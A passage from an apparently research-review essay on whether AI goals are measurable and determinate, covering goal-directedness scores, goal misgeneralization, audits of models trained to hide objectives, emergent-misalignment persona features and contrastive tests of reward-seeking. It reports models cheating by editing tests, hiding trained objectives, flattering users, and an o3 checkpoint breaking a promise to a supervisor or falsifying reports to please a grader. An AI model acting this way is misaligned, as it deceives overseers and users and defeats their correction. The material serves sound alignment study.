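Another approach is to propose a goal and ask how well it predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a formal score, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals is justified when it helps with prediction. For every level of competence at pursuing a proposed goal, they work out the most random behaviour consistent with it. They then take whichever of these models best predicts the agent's actual behaviour and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision between n options, the score is

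MEG = maxᵦ E[log πᵦ(action)] − log(1/n)

where πᵦ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for the proposed goal and E is the average over what the agent really does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, but so would one that always avoided it, because β can be negative. They mention that this is easy to fix by giving a minus sign to the score of any agent that does worse than chance.

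The choice of variables is a bigger problem. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's third pair again. The measure avoids this by scoring the agent's effects on the world instead of its actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

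Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, they point out, no route is better than any other, so the score is zero both for a mouse searching for cheese and for one wandering about. This is a limitation of the test, since the first mouse may have a definite goal that putting cheese in the maze would reveal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only reflect a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a stone, which can't move towards cheese whatever it wants. They mention a possible repair by Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what an agent is able to do and then measure how far it uses those abilities for the goal.

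Their second objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or to save it for later, or only to stop being hungry. The difficulty arises even when the true goal is known. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid in which reaching any of several squares earned a reward. The agent headed for the nearest ones, and a reward function covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one. Blocking the nearest squares would expose the mistake, just as swapping the cheese would show whether the mouse wanted that particular piece. Other questions about the goal may have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it, and a mouse probably has no attitude to that. The goal may be indeterminate in its details, as with the man who left his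 keycard at home, but it would still be true that the mouse wants cheese and isn't trying to avoid it.

Adding a second mouse creates a different difficulty. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, so the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This makes a goal hard to measure but no less definite.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main conclusion is that the score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They are right that it measures fit and that the researcher chooses the variables, but once those are fixed, the fit depends on what the system does. The mouse would score 0.19 for cheese no matter who did the calculation. To show that a system's goals are indeterminate, they would need rival goals that fit equally well in every environment and that nothing about the system's workings could separate. Their evidence against looking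 inside is thin. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that probes couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. But the networks had learned different tasks, so the failure may only show that those probes were inadequate.

The measure also can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the second as for the first. If the assistant could please its users only by telling them the truth, it would score at least as high for truth as for pleasing them, whatever it was after. It can please the user who wants to hear "Sydney" without telling the truth, so the two goals could get different scores. But a higher score for pleasing would count against the accuracy team's view only if the team had said beforehand how much error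 it would blame on the planner.

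## What have researchers found when looking for goals and beliefs inside networks?

An AI system's behaviour usually fits several goals, so some researchers have looked for a goal in the network itself, or changed what the network represents to see which goal its behaviour then fits. A finding from this work is more convincing if the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, if a second method gives the same result, and if it predicts what the network does in new situations.

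### Agents that learned the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, a player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed it. Agents made this mistake less often if the coin had sometimes been elsewhere during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

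So developers can't determine a network's goal just from knowing what it was rewarded for. The same doubt applies to many later studies, which treat a goal as known because the researchers trained the network to have it.

The agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) got a reward for reaching a yellow line in a maze. The colour and the shape always appeared together in training, so researchers had to offer them separately to find out which the agents preferred. An agent that prefers yellow has learned the wrong goal only if its designer wanted lines, but it prefers yellow either way.

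*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked inside an agent that searches mazes for cheese, and found channels (groups of activations arranged like a map) that track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced these activations with ones recorded in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else, to see whether the agent would go there instead. When the replacements came from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right, where the cheese had been during training. Perhaps the agent had two goals, the cheese and the corner, and the experiment interfered with only one. Or its only goal may have been the cheese, and it had a habit of trying the corner when the signal was unclear. The artificial mixture of activations might also have disrupted the network's normal processing.

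Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether its training signal had been sparse or dense, assuming that sparse signals go with goal-directedness. Even a perfect classifier might be detecting some other effect of sparse training, and it would not identify the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that two systems could pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They also cite a study in which El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracks a mouse's progress through a task. A search for a representation of the goal itself could miss this activity, even though the progress it tracks must be towards something.

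### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained a model on documents about what reward models (automatic graders used in training) score highly. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the model then behaved in the ways these graders were said to score highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that three of the four teams that investigated the model detected the objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of the teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

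This is encouraging, because the organisers knew the objective and the teams did not. But a team could find documents that described it, and a goal that arose by accident in training would leave no such documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator studied each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which gave the model many openings of raw text, outside the chat format, and collected its continuations.

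Tools for reading activations did less well, and SAEs helped little overall. For one set of models that opposed AI regulation, SAEs raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. Steering the models towards honesty (adding a direction associated with honest answers to their activations) reduced the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. Some of these failures may be due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often used its tools poorly.

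A guess counted as correct if it captured the behaviour, even if it gave the wrong motive. Some of the models deferred to users who were wrong, much like the assistant that switches to Sydney. The investigator found this deference in 17 of 64 runs through conversation alone, but that doesn't establish whether those models aim to please. The investigator also made mistakes about motives. When it read summaries of a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, it mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy.

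### Features that control misbehaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

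To find the cause, they ran an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then steered the model with each feature in turn, and ten had especially strong effects. Adding one of these to the original model made it misbehave, and subtracting one from a misaligned model made it behave better. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally dubious characters.

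It is less clear what these features imply about the model's goals. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened its tendency to imitate those who would give such answers. On this account, the model may be portraying someone malicious without having a malicious goal of its own, though a model that never stopped portraying the character could do the same harm as one that had the goal. Several other features respond to sarcasm. Someone who sarcastically recommends robbing a bank does not want anyone to do it, so the same sentence could come from opposite aims. Steering with different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

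The toxic persona feature gave some advance warning of misbehaviour. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the main test for misbehaviour still showed none. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive in others. One of those other tests measured whether a model confidently answers questions that need tools it doesn't have. Steering with the feature did not increase this kind of deception, so the feature's activity can be a sign of behaviour that the feature doesn't control.

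Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They looked at the features that had changed most during fine-tuning and chose about 30 per model whose labels seemed relevant, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. About a fifth of these produced misbehaviour when added to a well-behaved model. In the three models where they also tested random features from the same group, those almost never produced misbehaviour, so the labels were informative. But how much a feature had changed did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour.

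Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B at its most effective level produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning never produced more than 35% in any of the four models. Steering can therefore cause more misbehaviour than fine-tuning did, and a strong effect is not enough to show that fine-tuning worked through that feature. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the features that were best at causing misbehaviour also did not reliably remove it.

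Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found. The two groups selected features differently but used the same SAEs, so their agreement doesn't show that an SAE trained from a different random start would contain the same features.

### Do different methods find the same thing?

If all these kinds of bad data gave a model the same malicious goal, we might expect them to produce the same direction in its activations. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this in Qwen2.5 models with insecure code and with bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each kind of data, they subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. After they corrected for the uneven spread of the activations, the cosine similarities between the four directions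 were only 0.03 to 0.27, while repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Without the correction, the similarity between the financial and sports directions was 0.57 instead of 0.04.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found much more sharing in Qwen2.5-14B, before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional region for each of four subjects. The average overlap between regions was 0.513, on a scale where identical regions score 1 and chance would give 0.0008.

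The two results conflict less than they seem to. Drake and Eberstadt compared the changes that different training data made to models, while Nadaf compared the contrast between reckless and careful across subjects in a single model. Some of the overlap probably comes from using the same contrast each time, since contrasts in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. A model could have a general representation of a reckless speaker even if each kind of bad data changes the model in a largely different way.

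A third method also gave only a partial match. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a relative of the SAE that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the main misalignment feature had a cosine similarity of 0.171 to a separately calculated "toxic persona" direction. This is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions are about 80 degrees apart. The feature was about as similar to a "refusal persona" direction, at 0.175. The researchers suggest the feature combines several behaviours that other methods separate.

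Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched for attention heads instead of features. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on different bad advice and ranked 368 heads in each by how far they moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output:

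| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than shared location alone, though it comes from only nine prompts. All three copies started as the same network, so they may share these heads because fine-tuning reused what was already there. We can't tell from the heads' effect on misbehaviour whether they carry an aim, a tone or a view of who is speaking.

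Researchers have tested whether misbehaviour depends on a direction in a model's activations by suppressing that direction during training, with opposite results. Nadaf removed the persona region from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random region of the same size changed nothing. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

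Drake and Eberstadt think that, for openly harmful data such as this, the direction is only part of a more widely spread solution. Training may also have compensated for the steering and overshot once the steering stopped. That could not have happened in Nadaf's experiment, which removed anything training added along the targeted directions. But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked everything the data taught and not just a malicious persona. Neither experiment isolates a state we could call the goal of doing harm.

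### Changing a model's beliefs to reveal its goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks for models' goals by changing their beliefs and observing how their behaviour changes. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the explanation can't be that they assume the user shares it.

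Let p₁ be how often the first copy uses comprehensions, and p₂ how often the second does. The gap is

Δ = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

The score is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if the model sides with users. The researchers use this scale because plain percentages have little room to change near 0 or 100.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the intended target each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. That is plausible, but it also means the intended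 aims were an imperfect standard for checking the method, as the coin was in CoinRun.

The team then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against invented European laws. The model's preferences among those other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about.

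In the most worrying test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then has to break the promise to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. On the scale above, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, which suggests that it already assumed the grader did.

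The method also gave sensible results for models that the team had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had learned more than a memorised trick.

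These results are strong evidence that the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. They don't show that it wanted approval for its own sake. The researchers also count a model as reward-seeking if it wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The two kinds of model would behave differently if the grader could no longer affect anything else the model cared about, but the experiment did not test this. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run.

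### Did the model believe the documents?

The experiment works only if the model believes what it has read. The researchers cite work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that models apply facts taught in this way to related tasks, maintain them under hostile questioning, and represent them internally much as they represent real facts. One of the researchers' own failures also suggests that the model had done more than memorise sentences. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

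But models often answered direct questions about the documents correctly and then ignored the information while working. Even after the researchers changed the training to make the information more prominent, models seldom recalled it in some tasks. Asking a model and watching it work can lead to different conclusions about whether it believes something. A small gap might mean that the model doesn't care about the grader, or only that it didn't think of the documents.

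The same paper describes evidence from inside two Anthropic models without planted goals. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes found different internal states for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Both reading and changing the activations support the conclusion that the model keeps track of its grader and uses the information. However, a model whose only goal was to do its task well might also keep track of its grader.

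Researchers could use the contrastive method on the assistant that switches its answer to "Sydney". They could give one copy documents in which users enjoy being corrected, and another copy documents in which users resent it. If the assistant aims to please, the second copy should answer "Sydney" more often than the first when a user sounds sure. If it aims to be accurate and treats users' opinions as evidence, documents about how much users know should affect its answers more than documents about what they enjoy.

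## When do two decompositions disagree about a goal, and not only about its description?

Suppose the documents about what users enjoy did change the assistant's answers. One group of researchers then divides the network's activity into parts that include "pleasing the user", while another group finds a division that fits just as well and has no such part. An argument that this would leave the assistant's goals indeterminate goes as follows:

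1. A network has several decompositions that fit it equally well.
2. No fact about the network makes one of them the correct one.
3. We have to read a network's goals off one decomposition.
4. Decompositions that fit equally well can give different goals.
5. So there is no single true answer to the question of what the network's goals are.

These steps are a reconstruction from several works, none of which contains them all. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) comes close, arguing that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpreting an AI agent, so that a log of the agent's thoughts would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. But it starts from the rules for interpreting agents, not from decompositions.

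The experiments on dictionaries and circuits support the first premise, at least for decompositions that fit approximately. The second premise is disputed, because researchers who allow only linear alignment maps often think that later layers read their inputs linearly. The fourth premise needs evidence in each case. Two circuits that perform the same computation in different places don't imply different goals, and neither do two dictionaries that use different axes for the same region of activation space.

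The third premise is the weakest. We could attribute to the network only those goals on which all the good decompositions agree. A goal may also depend on things that no decomposition includes. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The mouse's goal depends partly on what is in its maze, so nobody could determine it from the mouse's brain alone. The premise can still seem obvious, because investigators always work with some decomposition. Chalmers describes the task as starting from computational facts such as "the algorithm it is running", which suggests that we have to choose an algorithm first.

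How well the decompositions fit also matters. A decomposition is exact if we can work out all of the network's activations from it, and can work out the decomposition from the activations. Two exact decompositions of the same network agree on everything it does on every input, even inputs nobody will ever try. If they disagree about a goal, the disagreement can't be about what the network will do.

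### One score, two lists of goals

Suppose a network chooses between answers by giving each one a score. For every answer it has two internal numbers, one for how much the user would approve and one for how accurate the answer is. (The example is invented, and the conclusions about it are original analysis, not findings from the literature.) The score is

score = 3 × approval + 1 × accuracy

This looks like a strong desire for approval and a weak one for accuracy. But we can also describe each answer by the sum of the two numbers and the difference between them, which amounts to using the diagonals of a graph as its axes. The same score is then

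score = 2 × (approval + accuracy) + 1 × (approval − accuracy)

The sum is high for answers that are both accurate and pleasing to the user. The difference is high for answers that please the user without being accurate, so we can call it flattery. The network now seems to have a main preference for answers that are both accurate and pleasing, and a weaker preference for flattery.

Here are three possible answers, with their scores before and after a researcher deletes one part by setting it to zero:

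| Answer | Approval, accuracy | Sum, difference | Score | Score without "approval" | Score without "flattery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Blunt | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tactful | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.5, −0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3 |

The unedited network chooses the flattering answer, and both descriptions predict this. If a developer deletes "approval", the network chooses the blunt answer. If the developer deletes "flattery", it chooses the tactful one.

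Each description correctly predicts the results of both edits, once we translate the other description's edit into its terms. For example, deleting "flattery" is the same as replacing both approval and accuracy with their average. The flattering answer then has 0.5 for each, and its score is 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, as in the table. So no experiment on this network could refute either description. They still disagree about which edit counts as removing one goal and leaving the rest alone.

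In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), the philosopher Peter Spirtes found the same pattern in causal variables generally. He points out that whatever we can state using height and weight, we can also state using height plus weight and height minus weight. He works through a case with two particles on a line. Let C be twice the first particle's position plus the second's, and let D be the first's plus twice the second's. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C without changing D requires moving both particles.

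We have a reason to think that the particles' positions are the right variables. The particles are in different places, so changing C alone would require two coordinated movements at the same instant, and no signal could travel fast enough to arrange them reliably. Spirtes doubts that this reason applies to most systems whose causes people study. A person's intelligence and personality, for instance, don't occupy separate regions of space. Two directions in a layer's activations usually don't either, because both are patterns across the same neurons.

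How a network computes and uses approval and accuracy could be another kind of reason to prefer one description. Suppose one earlier part computes approval from the user's stated opinion, and another computes accuracy from stored facts. Changing the stated opinion in the prompt could then change approval alone, which would favour the first description. If later layers used only the sum and the difference, that would favour the second. The same network might well do both.

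Whether the two descriptions disagree about a goal therefore depends on what it means to have one. If having a goal means being disposed to choose some outcomes over others, they agree, because they imply the same choices everywhere. But they disagree if it means having a part that someone could remove while everything else stayed the same, because they differ over what "everything else" is. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic alternative, in which researchers stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that helps them predict or control the network. Both descriptions meet that standard, so a developer can't use it to decide which edit to make.

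### Approximate decompositions can be wrong

Most published decompositions are approximate. SAEs leave some error, and circuits get some prompts wrong. Two approximate decompositions can imply different choices by the system, and then an experiment can show that one is mistaken.

Suppose a team claims that the network in the example cares only about approval, and that its score is 3 × approval. This formula scores the three answers 3, 0 and 1.8, which puts them in the right order. A fourth answer with 0.9 for approval and 0.9 for accuracy would score 2.7 under the formula, so the network should still choose the flattering answer. But the fourth answer's true score is 3.6, and the network chooses it, which reveals the team's mistake without anyone having to look inside the network.

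Disputes between approximate decompositions that make different predictions are therefore cases of underdetermination. By contrast, the question of which edit removes the network's desire for approval is incomplete, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, until someone specifies what has to stay the same.

Nearly all the disagreements researchers have measured between dictionaries or circuits are between approximate decompositions. These disagreements are weak evidence that goals are indeterminate, because a better method might remove them. The dispute about the Canberra assistant is also mostly between approximate accounts, unless each team keeps adding exceptions until its account fits everything the assistant does.

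### What every decomposition agrees on

One way to avoid the third premise is to call a claim about a network's goals determinately true if it holds on every admissible decomposition, determinately false if it fails on every one, and indeterminate if it holds on some and fails on others.

This borrows from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. We could draw the line for "bald" on either side of a man with thinning hair. Kit Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that making a sentence more precise should not change whether it is true. Since we could make "he is bald" either true or false, it was neither to begin with. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line, so the sentence is true of him.

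Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, apply much the same rule to causes. In their invented example, one type of cholesterol (LDL) causes heart disease and another (HDL) prevents it, but doctors measure only the total. A doctor can bring the total to a medium level with low LDL and high HDL, which gives a 10% risk of heart disease, or with high LDL and low HDL, which gives an 80% risk. "The effect of medium cholesterol" is then ambiguous, and reporting either number alone would be misleading. In a contrasting case, both ways of reaching a medium level give a 30% risk, so the effect on heart disease is determinate, though the effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous.

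Applying this rule to the network's goals is a further step that neither Fine nor Spirtes and Scheines take. Let the two descriptions of the score be the only admissible ones. These claims are then true on both:

- Given the three answers in the table, the network prefers the flattering one.
- Between two equally accurate answers, it prefers the one that users approve of more.
- It will accept a loss of accuracy if the gain in approval is more than a third as large.

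The claim that flattery is one of the network's separate goals is indeterminate, because it is true on one description and false on the other. The claim that the network would choose the tactful answer if it lost its desire to be liked is indeterminate for the same reason. But a developer can still get a definite answer about whether the network would ever give up accuracy to win approval, and how much it would give up, because both descriptions give the same answer.

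Something similar can hold for internal structure. In many language models, the difference between the internal vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear property like this, so does every model with the same output probabilities. Their theorem compares different models, not decompositions of one model, but it shows that output probabilities can determine some informative facts about a network's internals even when they don't determine many others.

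Smith and colleagues take a similar view of beliefs. They think rival attributions may limit how specific we can be about what a system believes, without making its beliefs meaningless. Likewise, under the rule about admissible decompositions, broad claims about goals will tend to be safer than detailed ones.

The rule has an odd consequence. If there are only two admissible descriptions, and each makes either approval or flattery a separate part, then it is true that either approval or flattery is a separate goal of the network, but it is not true of either one in particular. Some people find this hard to accept in a theory of truth. It matters less to a developer, who can drop the phrase "separate goal" and state which edit to perform.

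### Who decides which decompositions are admissible?

If we admit every reversible change of variables, hardly any claim about separate goals will survive. We could treat the whole score as one quantity and say that the network has a single goal. We could also write the score as

score = 3 × (approval + 2 × accuracy) − 5 × accuracy

This gives 3, 1 and 2.7 again, but the weight on accuracy is now −5. That is the effect of raising accuracy by 1 while keeping approval + 2 × accuracy constant, which means lowering approval by 2, so the negative weight doesn't show that the network dislikes accuracy. We can infer what a network values from a weight only if we also know what is being held constant. The claims about which answers the network prefers don't change.

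At the other extreme, we could allow only one decomposition. Every claim about the network's goals would then be settled, but only because we had chosen that decomposition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge ways of drawing the line for a vague word by their simplicity, fruitfulness and closeness to existing usage, because we can't judge them by whether they are true. If decompositions were like this, two companies with different purposes could disagree about the separate goals of one network without either being wrong. They would still have to agree about the result of any edit to the network.

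Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, propose starting from actions instead of variables. They point out that the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. If someone works less and exercises more, it is unclear whether the person intervened on work or on exercise, and the answer may seem to depend on what the person intended. Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore first decide which actions count as elementary, and then define the causal structure so that each elementary action changes only one mechanism.

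For a network, the elementary actions could be the changes that developers make, such as editing a direction in the activations or rewriting a prompt. This would make the choice of decomposition less arbitrary, but not unique. A developer who can delete "approval" can usually delete "flattery" just as easily, because each is a direction in the same space. Spirtes makes the same point about medicine, where one drug might change only LDL and another might change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL.

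Philosophers disagree about how far the choice of variables reflects the system itself. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to a broad class of linear models and takes it to suggest that there is no single correct set of causal variables. He then examines whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help us choose. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing well.

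Some criteria depend on the network more than on its investigators. Suppose the weight on approval varies from one type of conversation to another, while the weight on accuracy stays at 1. If approval drops from 3 to 2, for example, only that number changes in the first description, but both numbers change in the second, where the weights on the sum and the difference go from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. Regular variation like this would be a fact about the network and a good reason to prefer the first description. Preferring it for this reason fits the view of Geiger and colleagues that we should prefer descriptions that help us predict behaviour in new settings. Without such variation, convenience may be the best reason to choose one description over the other.

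### Can more training settle a goal?

A network might have no settled goal now but acquire one through further training. In the example, training can also show which parts change separately. (This, too, is original analysis, and it assumes very simple training that adjusts the two weights directly.)

Suppose developers repeatedly show the network the flattering and blunt answers and train it to prefer the blunt one. Each step lowers the weight on approval and raises the weight on accuracy by the same amount. If they stop when the weights have gone from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, the three answers score 2, 2 and 3. Deleting "flattery" gives the same scores, because in the second description the training has lowered the weight on flattery from 1 to 0 and changed nothing else.

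Now suppose they train the network to prefer an equally inaccurate answer that users don't approve of at all over the flattering one. This lowers only the weight on approval. When that weight reaches 0, the scores are 0, 1 and 0.9, the same scores that deleting "approval" would give. In the second description, both weights have changed.

So the examples used in training can determine which goal the training removes, even if developers would describe both programmes as "training the model not to flatter". But we can't tell from the result which goals the network had before, because the training changed it. Training settles which answers the network prefers afterwards, but its goals can still be described in more than one way. A network with weights of 2 and 2 might have two equal goals, or the single goal of being good on both counts.

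### Can reflection settle a goal?

An advanced AI might also settle its own goals by thinking about them. In *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, Nate Soares (2023) expects the first minds people build to be messy, with no clearly separate goal. He thinks an AI will have resolved many of its internal tensions by the time it becomes strongly superintelligent, and will then at least behave as though it has one particular goal.

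In a comment on Soares's post, Rob Bensinger gives the example of an AI that starts out trying to make watery stuff. It then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form called deuterium. Bensinger imagines three outcomes:

- Parts of the AI favour different kinds of water, and they keep undoing each other's work.
- The AI reflects and concludes that it values only heavy water.
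- It decides to spend 90% of its resources on heavy water and 10% on ordinary water.

In the second outcome, we could say that the AI changed its goal, or that it kept the goal and learned what the goal referred to. Bensinger thinks this distinction may be unimportant or arbitrary, because both kinds of AI are likely to behave the same way. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies the probability that something is valuable by how valuable it would be, and only the product affects its choices. A 90% chance that heavy water is worth 10 and a 45% chance that it is worth 20 both give 9, so an observer may be unable to tell whether the probability or the value has changed.

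Whether the goal was settled before the AI reflected depends on how it would have reflected in other circumstances. (This is original analysis; Bensinger doesn't discuss it.) If the AI would have chosen heavy water whatever it read first and whatever order it considered the arguments in, it already had a stable disposition to value heavy water. Lewis's physical facts include what would have happened if things had gone differently, so they would include this disposition. It would be reasonable to say that the AI valued heavy water all along, or at least that it was already bound to end up valuing it.

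If the outcome depended on an accident, such as which article about deuterium the AI read first, reflection would have created the preference. Before the AI reflected, "it values heavy water" would have been indeterminate. This rule is like the one about admissible decompositions, except that the claim has to hold on every admissible course of reflection. Someone still has to decide which courses are admissible. For example, it isn't obvious whether to include one in which a persuasive user talks the AI into preferring ordinary water.

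Reflection may also never produce a final answer. Another commenter, PabloAMC, objects that goals involve abstractions such as "human" and "happier", which can change as an agent learns. An agent uncertain in this way might avoid irreversible actions, such as converting all the ordinary water it can find, in case it later concludes that it valued ordinary water. Its caution would be an observable fact even if there were not yet a fact about which kind of water it wanted.

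## Does interpretation by an outside observer yield one answer?

The network that weighed approval against accuracy seemed to have different goals depending on how we divided it into parts. On one family of views, this shouldn't worry us, because a goal belongs to the whole system, and to have a goal is to be best interpreted as having it. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes the view using an imaginary ideal interpreter, who has all the relevant evidence and never misuses it, but doesn't know in advance what the subject thinks. A system believes or wants something if and only if this interpreter would say so. Different ways of dividing the network would then matter only if they changed the interpreter's verdict.

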